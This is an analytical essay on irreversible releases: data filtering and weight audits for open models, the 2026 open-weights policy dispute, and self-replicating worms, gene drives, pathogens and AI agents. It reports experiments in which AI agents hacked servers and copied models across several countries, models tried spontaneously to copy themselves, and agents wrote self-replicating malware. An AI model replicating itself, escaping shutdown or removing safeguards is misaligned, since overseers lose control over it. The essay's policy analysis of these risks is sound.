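In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats and removed documents that contained at least two. In one version, a second program reviewed some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The filtered models did badly on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but their other abilities did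 not decline.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question, as a search tool might do. None of the defences the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

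A newer study makes the protection look weaker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that reversing the 2025 safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. This estimate is compatible with the earlier result, because the older safeguards cost so little to remove that even many times that amount is affordable.

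Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins in a large database and others on the same database without its viral proteins.

The filter partly worked. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations much better at the largest size than at the smallest. Filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Most of the shortfall on viral proteins was in a single family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference to predictions for the family that includes influenza.

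Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This took at most about $80 of computer time for the largest model and roughly $15 for a model about a fifth of its size. Nobody has shown how the cost would grow for much bigger models. If it rose in proportion to size, reversing the filter in a model of 3 trillion parameters would cost about $80,000, which would deter most hobbyists but no government.

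Access to the removed data mattered more than money. The team used protein sequences from a public database, so an attacker could easily obtain what the filter had removed. Filtering should stay effective for longer when the dangerous material is scarce or secret, which is one reason to protect the small share of biological data that would help most with misuse.

Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the full version for trusted users. A guardian could then block the release of a dangerous ability without blocking the whole model, provided that outsiders could not easily retrain the published part to restore that ability.

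### Full-access audits

Asking a model questions shows an auditor the behaviour that its safeguards allow. With the weights, the auditor can also remove the safeguards, train the model for misuse and measure the result. This is a better guide to what will happen after the weights are published, when strangers can do the same.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI delayed publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 to test worst-case misuse first. Outsiders later produced hundreds of modified versions, so OpenAI was right to test more than the version it planned to publish.

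An audit can only test attacks known at the time. Published weights stay available while attackers find better methods and connect the model to more powerful tools. If a later test of a hosted model reveals a new danger, the company can restrict the model. Auditors can retest a published model too, but nobody can recall the weights if the result is bad. Before approving an open release, a guardian should therefore want a wide margin between what the altered model can do and what would be dangerous.

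### What blocking one release would gain

Critics of restrictions argue that a single open release changes little, because another model of similar ability will soon be public. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether closing off one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can get it easily.

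This gap measures how long open models take to match closed ones, not how long a particular open release stays ahead of other open models. On one index of general ability, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, three points behind the best closed American model. The previous open leader, GLM-5.2, scored 51 (Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). If a guardian had blocked only K3, people would still have had GLM-5.2, and would have gained the other six points when the next rival released its model.

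A guardian with authority over every developer could achieve a much longer delay. Such authority is more practical for weights than for most scientific findings, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips and a guardian could identify in advance the few companies that have enough. Small laboratories that independently discover the same method are much harder to find.

The benefit of a delay also depends on the danger. A few months can help considerably against cyberattacks, since companies can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally capable open models. Security researchers told NPR that closed models may still give defenders this advantage. A delay helps less against biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that capable models could soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence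 would take years even in the best case. If it took three years, a four-month delay would cover only a ninth of that time.

### Defenders with their own copies

Open models also help people respond to attacks. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. CBS reports that the company used open-weight models instead.

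This case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct honest work, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because a developer can give trusted defenders a hosted version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But this access has to be arranged before an emergency, and it depends on the developer and its government. The order of 12 June also cut off Mythos 5's users, which gives foreign defenders a sound reason to want a model that the US government can't switch off.

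Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly each side can use what it learns. A software company that finds a flaw can often release a fix within days, although some customers will be slow to install it. Vaccines take longer because they must be tested and manufactured. Open access to the same model could therefore improve security in one field and weaken it in another.

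### Old weights

Published weights also lose importance as better models appear, so on this view most consequences of a release are temporary even though the release itself is permanent. Few people today would choose the 2023 LLaMA over a current open model, and a guardian that had spent years hunting for its copies would have wasted its effort.

The argument works well for harms that depend on having a better model than one's opponents. An old model that finds software flaws is less useful once newer models have found and repaired them. But some abilities remain just as dangerous after better models appear. A model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon could still do so ten years later, and by then a beginner might be able to run it on a cheap computer.

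### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The release of Kimi K3 made these questions a political dispute. GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would require a licence for American access to their models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that officials preferred bans on particular models.

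On 24 July a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. It began with just over 20 companies and later had well over 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they consider prohibition the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that if the world depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

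Amodei replied a few days later in a post on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the economic argument. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

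Both sides had money at stake. Most of the signatories had business interests in open models, according to The Decoder, and cheap open models compete with the models Anthropic sells. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. The reported lobbying is in tension with Amodei's public position, although supporting some limits is not the same as wanting a ban on all open weights.

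The two sides agreed that nobody can withdraw published weights. They disagreed about how much harm the weights would do and who should have to show that a release was safe. A guardian would face the same disagreement after establishing that a release was irreversible, so it would need more than that finding to decide whether to use its veto.

White House officials told AI companies on 4 August that its new testing programme would leave out open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes the programme as voluntary, and CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exclusion applied "at least for now". A guardian with a veto over irreversible actions would instead examine open models and leave hosted ones alone, because their owners can switch them off. This would give companies with closed models a lasting advantage over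 their open competitors, so the guardian could concentrate power by following its rule.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the United States would hand leadership in them to other countries. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats government restriction as the greater danger, to both innovation and liberty. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, which keeps a check before the irreversible step of release while leaving openness the norm.

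China, whose companies publish the most popular open models, was meanwhile becoming more cautious. President Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech on 17 July. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that nine days earlier Reuters had revealed talks between the Commerce Ministry and leading AI companies about curbing foreign access to the companies' best models (CNAS, 2026). One option was to bar public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging system in which developers could publish basic models freely, advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside the country.

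On 16 October two Chinese ministries published draft export controls along these lines. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would forbid exporting AI with strong abilities to attack computer systems, escape from test environments or copy itself. Developers would need a licence to export other advanced models, such as those with at least two trillion parameters. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source AI exports could receive automatic licences. Colville thinks the central question is whether this means a little extra paperwork or real control over what companies publish.

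The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 is larger than the proposed threshold, but its weights were already available, so the rules would apply mainly to its successors. The exemption is sensible because a licence requirement can't recall published weights, but it also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. The ministries may have anticipated this. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, including unfinished ones, although the draft was open for a month of comments. CNAS's October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the proposal as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

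By late November, congressional committees were more worried about depending on Chinese models than about the permanence of open releases. A House report found that Chinese open models were widely used across the American economy and that cost was a major reason, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about the security risks but agrees with its recommendation that the United States build up its own open models.

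## Self-replicating agents and organisms

A microbe needs hosts, a computer worm needs machines with a suitable flaw, and an AI agent that copies itself needs processors that can run it. People can therefore get rid of a replicator by depriving it of what it needs until it dies out. This does not work on a file of model weights, which can sit on a disk for decades without using any energy.

A release is irreversible in the self-propagating sense if the released thing copies itself faster than people can remove the copies. Informational irreversibility, by contrast, depends on whoever holds the copies. Removal may later become faster than copying, once people have a vaccine or a software patch.

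### Below one until the last copy

Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it disappears. The number of copies grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. If there are 10,000 copies at the start, the expected number after g generations is 10,000 × Rᵍ.

| Generations | R = 0.8 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
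| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 25,900 |
| 20 | 115 | 67,300 |
| 42 | 0.85 | about 550,000 |

To undo such a release, people have to hold R below 1 until the last copy is gone. Some copies may survive even when the expected number remaining is below one. In a simple model where the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, there is about a one in four chance that some copies survive after 42 generations. It takes about 57 generations to be 99% sure that none do.

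Recalling inert copies means finding every one, whereas people can miss some copies of a replicator if those copies leave too few successors to sustain the population. But a single sweep achieves less against a replicator than against a file, because the surviving copies multiply. If searchers destroy 99% of the copies and R then returns to 2, the population regains its old size within seven generations.

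Replicators can also change. Suppose each new copy has a one in 100,000 chance of altering in a way that raises its R above 1. At R = 0.8, 10,000 copies produce about 40,000 more before dying out, so there is a 33% chance that at least one new copy escapes control. At R = 0.5, they produce only 10,000 more, and the chance falls to about 10%. Pushing R just below 1 is therefore much riskier than pushing it far below.

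Chance also matters at the start of a release. With R at 1.1, a single escaped copy has an 82% chance of leaving no lasting line of descendants, but after 20 separate escapes there is a 98% chance that at least one has left such a line. A laboratory that has had several harmless accidents may therefore only have been lucky.

R also depends on the replicator's surroundings. It equals the rate at which a copy makes new copies multiplied by the average time a copy lasts, so people can lower R by making copying harder or by finding copies sooner.

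### Two computer worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the internet. By one rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. Morris had not designed it to destroy anything, but it copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until many were too slow to use. A friend posted an apology that night with advice on stopping the worm, but the disruption kept the message from most of the people who needed it.

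Programmers at several universities took the program apart and circulated repairs within about two days. The worm existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting a repaired machine removed it permanently. R fell below 1 and the worm died out. The release was irreversible only in the informational sense. The code survives, including on a disk at the Computer History Museum in California, but it is harmless now because hardly any machine it could infect is still running.

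Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, lasted far longer, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited a month before the worm appeared. By January 2009, estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from 9 million to 15 million. An alliance of companies and researchers blocked most of the web addresses through which Conficker's makers could have sent it instructions. This limited the harm but left the worm on the machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, after the makers had abandoned the worm. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

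If the number of Conficker infections fell from 10 million to 1 million in six years, it halved about every 22 months. At that pace, the last copy would disappear about 42 years after the peak. This estimate is rough because the counts come from different methods, and it may be too low, since there were still around half a million infections in 2019 by a later estimate. Conficker's R was below 1 for most of this time, but the worm persisted because each copy lasted for years on a computer whose owner had not noticed it or did not care.

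### Gene drives

An ordinary gene has a one in two chance of passing from a parent to each offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Some researchers hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria or to reduce their numbers.

In the simplest model, animals mate at random, the drive never fails to copy itself and it does its carriers no harm. If w is the share of gene copies that lack the drive, the share in the next generation is

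w′ = w²

If 1% of the gene copies carry the drive at the start, w is 0.99. The drive's share reaches 47% after six generations and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would stay near 1%.

In a population of steady size, an ordinary gene has an R of 1. A perfect gene drive has an R of 2 while it is rare. If the drive reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction s, its R is 2(1 − s), which is above 1 as long as s is less than a half. A drive can therefore spread through a species while harming every animal that carries it. In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London reported a drive that made caged populations of a malaria mosquito collapse within 11 generations.

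Wild populations are harder to alter, because some animals have or develop versions of the target gene that the drive cannot change. Several researchers had expected this resistance to stop a drive from spreading far. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, tested this with mathematical models based on laboratory results. In the models, resistance kept a drive from reaching every animal in a large population, but even the least effective drive then reported was likely to spread widely. A small release often spread through the local population and then into others connected to it by only a few migrants. A field trial on an island could therefore amount to a release everywhere the species lives. These results come from models, and fully testing them in the wild would require releasing such a drive.

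Some gene drives are meant to stay local. A threshold drive spreads only if its share of the population exceeds a certain level, so a few migrants cannot establish it elsewhere. People could remove it by releasing enough unmodified animals to bring its share back below the threshold. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next one spread. The first part has nothing to help it, so it gradually disappears, followed by the second, and so on until the drive stops spreading. Both designs build a low long-run R into the organism, though the daisy chain relies on its parts never joining into one that can spread without help.

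Researchers have also proposed a reversal drive, a second drive that spreads through the altered population and overwrites the first drive's change. Kevin Esvelt and his co-authors, who described the idea in 2014, acknowledged that this would not restore the original genome. The animals might regain the lost trait, but they would keep DNA from the copying machinery, and any ecological damage done in the meantime might remain. In a 2017 model by Michael Vella and colleagues, some reversal drives failed to eliminate the first drive, and the two persisted together or rose and fell in cycles.

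Even a working reversal drive would not make the change reversible by everyone's standards. A farmer who cares only whether an insect eats the crop might call the change reversible, but a conservationist who values an unaltered wild species would not. A guardian would have to choose between these standards before the first release, because the reversal drive is itself a replicator that nobody can recall.

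### Smallpox

Smallpox shows that people can undo even a very large spread. Historical outbreaks suggest that each case led to between three and six others where nobody was immune. If the number is five, R falls to 1 when four-fifths of the population is immune, since each case then infects only one person. In the later years of the eradication campaign, health workers found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, so they did not have to reach that share everywhere.

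The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. A laboratory escape in Birmingham, England, killed one person the next year, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. Eradication was easier because the virus had no animal host, its rash made most cases easy to recognise, and the vaccine protected people for years. Few other diseases have all of these features, which is one reason smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated.

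Scientists published the smallpox virus's genome in the early 1990s, more than a decade after the disease was eradicated. Eradication ended the virus's spread, but nobody can take back the published genome, which could in principle help someone start that spread again. Researchers showed why this matters when they synthesized horsepox, a related virus.

Stored samples are a further problem because a frozen virus, like a computer file, can persist without reproducing. It needs no hosts and can outlast the outbreak it came from. Two official laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of it could still grow. H1N1 influenza stopped circulating in people in 1957 and reappeared almost unchanged in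 1977, probably from a stored sample released through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

An organism's spread can also be irreversible when no secret has been disclosed. A landowner released a small number of rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants spread across most of the continent. Controlling information could not have prevented the damage.

### AI agents in tests

An AI agent is a model running inside a program that lets it carry out tasks on a computer. To replicate, it would have to gain access to another machine, copy the model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy, which would then have to do the same.

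In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed this danger, which it called "rogue replication". It concluded that authorities probably couldn't practically shut down hidden clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still considered a separate test threshold for replication a lower priority than measuring general autonomy.

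The UK AI Security Institute took a more detailed approach in 2025 with RepliBench, whose 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

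The institute cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent has to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. With an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete the sequence only 13% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, likewise judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

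Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". Of the two 2025 studies they assessed, one found that models could copy themselves, but they read the other, RepliBench, as evidence that models still fell short. Their review covers only models available by mid-2025. They also note that the most realistic experiment may be one that no responsible researcher can run, since it would mean releasing an agent onto the internet to see whether it spread.

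### From single steps to whole copies

By May 2026, agents were completing the whole sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

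The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. Qwen models copied themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single processor. The researchers also gave this model one instruction on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

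These targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had arranged for every copy to find the next machine. The results over several generations are better evidence about self-propagation than the 81%. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, but its copies succeeded in 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had one attempt, R would be far below 1 and replication would soon stop. If each copy could try 17 similar machines, with a 6% chance at each, R would be just above 1. The chance would be much lower against machines with proper defences, but there are far more than 17 machines on the internet. The experiment did not measure how many a copy could try before somebody stopped it.

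Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow have since built a prototype that runs its AI model on the processors of the computers it takes over. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes it in his newsletter *Import AI 467* as a self-sustaining virus. Cutting off a customer account would not stop it, because it does not depend on a hosted model.

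### Cheap devices

An AI replicator may be able to survive outside data centres, which have few owners and large electricity bills. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, using cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

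GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, completed the whole sequence, as did stronger models. These tests were also simplified, and The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that they left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights could follow soon afterwards. That estimate is an extrapolation, and small models could pass simplified tests well before they can spread through real homes.

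They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one infected device would become about a million in 60 days. At that rate, each copy would make a new one every 4.3 days on average, so defenders could bring R below 1 by disconnecting or cleaning devices in less than 4.3 days on average. They would have much more time to respond than defenders had with the Morris worm. Conficker is still a warning, because owners may be even less likely to check an old television box than an office computer.

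A repair would also be less final, because an AI agent might work out how to use an unfamiliar device, whereas the Morris worm could use only the flaws its author had programmed into it. Repairing one flaw could lower R only until a copy of the agent found another. Even if people stopped every running copy of an agent built on GLM-5.2, the weights would still be public and, like the smallpox genome, could help somebody start again. In a few of the May experiments, agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the machine they were on.

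### Starving an agent

An agent that rents computers has to pay for them, which gives authorities another way to lower R. Hosting companies usually require a means of payment and sometimes check a customer's identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of reporting by TechCrunch, reports that researchers still consider getting and paying for lasting access to servers an important obstacle. One of them, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks unauthorised copying is more likely inside an AI company, where the servers and software for running powerful models already exist.

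The obstacle would shrink if agents could earn money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title to mean an AI system that pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement, and describes such systems as a near-term possibility. People have already used agents to trade and do freelance work for profit. A profitable agent is harder to deprive of machines than a worm because it can buy new ones when it loses them, and its customers may not know or care who is selling to them. But it still has to earn more than it spends while competing with people and with agents that have owners, and earning money leaves records.

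Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security made a similar argument in a November report, according to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian summary. He thinks an agent could start trying to survive because somebody told it to, because its task never ended, or because it concluded that staying in operation was the best way to complete the task. If such agents built untraceable, decentralised infrastructure, the loss of control could be irreversible. He recommends testing for this in secure environments and preparing to limit the damage if prevention fails. His example of an early attempt is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed that its AI could support itself and reproduce, although agents' abilities were still limited then.

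### Whether agents would try

Most of these tests measure what agents can do when asked to replicate. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when the service they were running came under strain and they had access to a cluster of machines. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulation in which agents that did not know about one another were told only to translate a program into different programming languages. When their work conflicted, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours. The agents were spreading a tool they had made rather than copying themselves, but a guardian would have to consider that risk too.

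An agent's intentions matter less to a guardian than they first appear to, because a person can launch a replicator deliberately, as people have launched ordinary computer worms for decades. The replicator will spread in the same way whether or not the model would have started by itself. If models do not try to replicate spontaneously, a guardian can expect fewer accidental escapes.

Developers now give replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. These changes are defensible, since general tests of autonomy may give an earlier warning. But they mean that a guardian could not rely on the companies alone to tell it when a model had become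 able to replicate.

### Probes that build more probes

The hardest replicator to recall would be a self-replicating interstellar probe, which is still hypothetical. It would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the material there and send them on. Suppose one leaves at half the speed of light for a star 10 light years away, and ten years later people decide to stop it and send a chaser at 60% of the speed of light. The probe arrives in year 20 and the chaser nearly seven years after that. If the probe needs only five years to build and launch two copies, there are two more probes to stop by the time the chaser arrives, travelling in different directions.

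A chaser could keep up with the probes only by replicating too. Starting with one probe, 37 doublings produce more than 100 billion, a common low estimate of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Travel time would slow the spread, since a probe moving at half the speed of light needs about 200,000 years to cross the galaxy, but this would be little help to a chaser that was already behind. A replicating chaser would resemble a reversal drive, because even if it destroyed every probe, the chasers would remain.

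The builders could design the probes to obey a radio command to stop. The command would travel at the speed of light and overtake them, so the launch would be reversible as long as every copy kept the receiver and the instruction to obey. A single faulty copy that ignored the command and went on replicating would defeat this precaution.

Beyond the galaxy, the expansion of the universe sets a firmer limit. Distant galaxies are moving out of range of anything that leaves Earth. A probe sent to one near the edge of that range could arrive, but a chaser leaving later at the same speed never would. A command to stop, if sent late enough, could not reach the probe either. A guardian could keep R at zero by stopping the first launch, but once the probes had passed that limit, nobody on Earth could affect R.

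## Whether releases need a definition of their own

A laboratory that posts a virus's sequence, a company that uploads model weights and a student who starts a computer worm each take a small action that nobody can fully undo. A guardian's rule could cover these actions with the single word "irreversible" or give releases their own test. The argument for a separate test has four steps.

1. A veto stops an act before it happens, so the guardian needs a test that it can apply beforehand.
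2. The physical and institutional tests give wrong answers about releases.
3. No change of threshold on those tests corrects the answers.
4. Releases therefore need their own test.

### What a guardian can know beforehand

A guardian has to decide before it knows who will download a file or what they will do with it. But it can often find out in advance whether the file copies itself, whether it will go to strangers, and how many organisations would have to cooperate in a recall. The forecast is still uncertain, but a guardian can act on an estimate, as engineers do when they approve a bridge based on expected traffic.

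The alternative is to let people release what they like and punish them if harm follows, as courts do with most dangerous conduct. The threat of punishment may deter a company with a lot to lose, but it is little use against someone who is anonymous, bankrupt or dead by the time of the trial. Nor can a fine make released information secret again. The guardian can therefore protect against releases only by acting before they happen.

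### Adding knowledge to the physical test

When a pathogen paper appears on a website, the only material change is to a few magnetised regions on a disk, which the disk's owner could reverse in a second. The physical test therefore counts the publication as reversible. The relative reachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues designed for robots has the same flaw if its states record only material things. People can still reach every state they could reach before, so the penalty is 0.

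*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) notes that research on machines' side effects has mostly concerned physical changes, such as broken vases. An epistemic side effect is a change in what people or machines know or believe that was not part of the task. Klassen and colleagues think such changes may be more dangerous than physical ones and harder to avoid, because nobody can directly observe them.

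The obvious repair is to add knowledge to the states. Suppose an author knows a fact, n outsiders do not, and each state records which of the outsiders know it. There are 2ⁿ such states. People can learn the fact but cannot unlearn it, so once k outsiders know it, only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states remain reachable. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

Under this formula, telling one person scores 0.5, telling two scores 0.75 and telling ten scores 0.999, so a million further readers add almost nothing. Telling one person therefore counts as half as damaging as worldwide publication. The formula also ignores content: telling a neighbour about a surprise party scores the same 0.5 as telling her how to make a virus spread. This test counts every conversation as irreversible, so a guardian using it could veto any of them.

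A defender of the physical test can answer that nobody has to record every fact. Relative reachability weights every state equally, according to *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of these measures. But designers still choose what the states record, and they could include whether outsiders can make the pathogen and leave out surprise parties. The measure would then register the paper but not the gossip. This answer works, but only because the designers have added informational irreversibility to the list of states instead of the text of the rule, and the test misses the paper until they do.

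Relative reachability also misses most of what a release changes, because it counts only the states that become harder to reach, and a release mostly makes states easier to reach. Hardly anyone could start an epidemic before the paper, and more people can afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues also tried penalties that count both losses and gains in reachability. In one of their test worlds, a machine can disable its own off switch to finish its task. When they measured change against what would have happened had the machine done nothing, penalizing only losses did not stop it from disabling the switch, but penalizing gains as well did. They warn that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable change. A guardian that treated every new ability as damage would block vaccines as well as weapons.

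Klassen and colleagues judged a change in belief by its effect on other people. In their simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to use the fridge. One cupboard contains food that the person doesn't know has expired. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the person correctly learns that there is food inside, eats it and falls ill. The illness and lost time reduce the person's score by 8 points. A robot that considered only its own task left the cupboard open, as did one that considered the person's interests but assumed the person could see everything. A third robot, whose reward allowed for what the person would and would not know, took one extra step to close it.

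So a machine can distinguish a harmful truth from a harmless one without treating all knowledge as damage. But the third robot did this by estimating harm, without considering whether anyone could undo the disclosure. The researchers also wrote out the possible plans by hand for one person with one errand, whereas a guardian would have to predict what a world of readers might do.

The claim that the physical test misjudges releases is weakest for living things. The rabbits released in Australia changed the landscape, and nobody has reversed the change, so the physical test covers them as long as the guardian looks a few decades ahead. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also handles replication without a special rule about copying. Its examples are the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a full cauldron, and a machine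 that paints every car pink with tiny replicators, which keep replicating after the last car is painted. A machine designed to keep its effects small would avoid both outcomes because the effects are larger than necessary. A computer worm is a harder case because it can pass through a million machines without leaving any lasting material change.

### Repealing a permission

Under the institutional test, a change to a law, power or arrangement is reversible if some available procedure can undo it. Suppose a ministry permits open releases of powerful models in March, a company uploads one in April, and the ministry withdraws the permission in May. The procedure has worked as intended, and the law is back where it started. The whole episode therefore counts as reversible, even though the file is on thousands of disks and withdrawing the permission doesn't affect those copies.

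In the institutional test, "power" was meant to cover powers that a law or an office confers, such as a ruler's power to cancel elections. If it also covers ordinary abilities, the test catches the release, because the upload gave outsiders the ability to run the model and no procedure takes it away. But the test would also catch teaching a child to read, since no parliament can take that ability away. It then has the same fault as a reachability measure that records every fact.

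A parliament could still make it a crime to possess the file. Law-abiding holders would delete their copies, and companies would stop running the model for customers. This might prevent a lot of harm, as controls on uranium do, but the people least inclined to obey the law would keep their copies.

### Whose options a release removes

An option-value test looks more promising. A laboratory with an unpublished method can keep it secret or publish it later, but once it publishes, it no longer has that choice. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value*, an article from the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as 1 divided by the direct cost of returning to A. Its example is a group that becomes a political movement, which may be easy to do and very hard to undo. A release is an extreme case, with a reversibility of 0 if no amount of money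 would bring the secret back.

But everyone who reads the method gains options, such as building the pathogen or designing a vaccine against it. Everyone who downloads a weights file gains thousands of possible uses and can return to their own earlier situation by deleting it. A guardian that added up individuals' options would conclude that an open release creates more of them than almost any other act, and that a veto would prevent people from gaining them.

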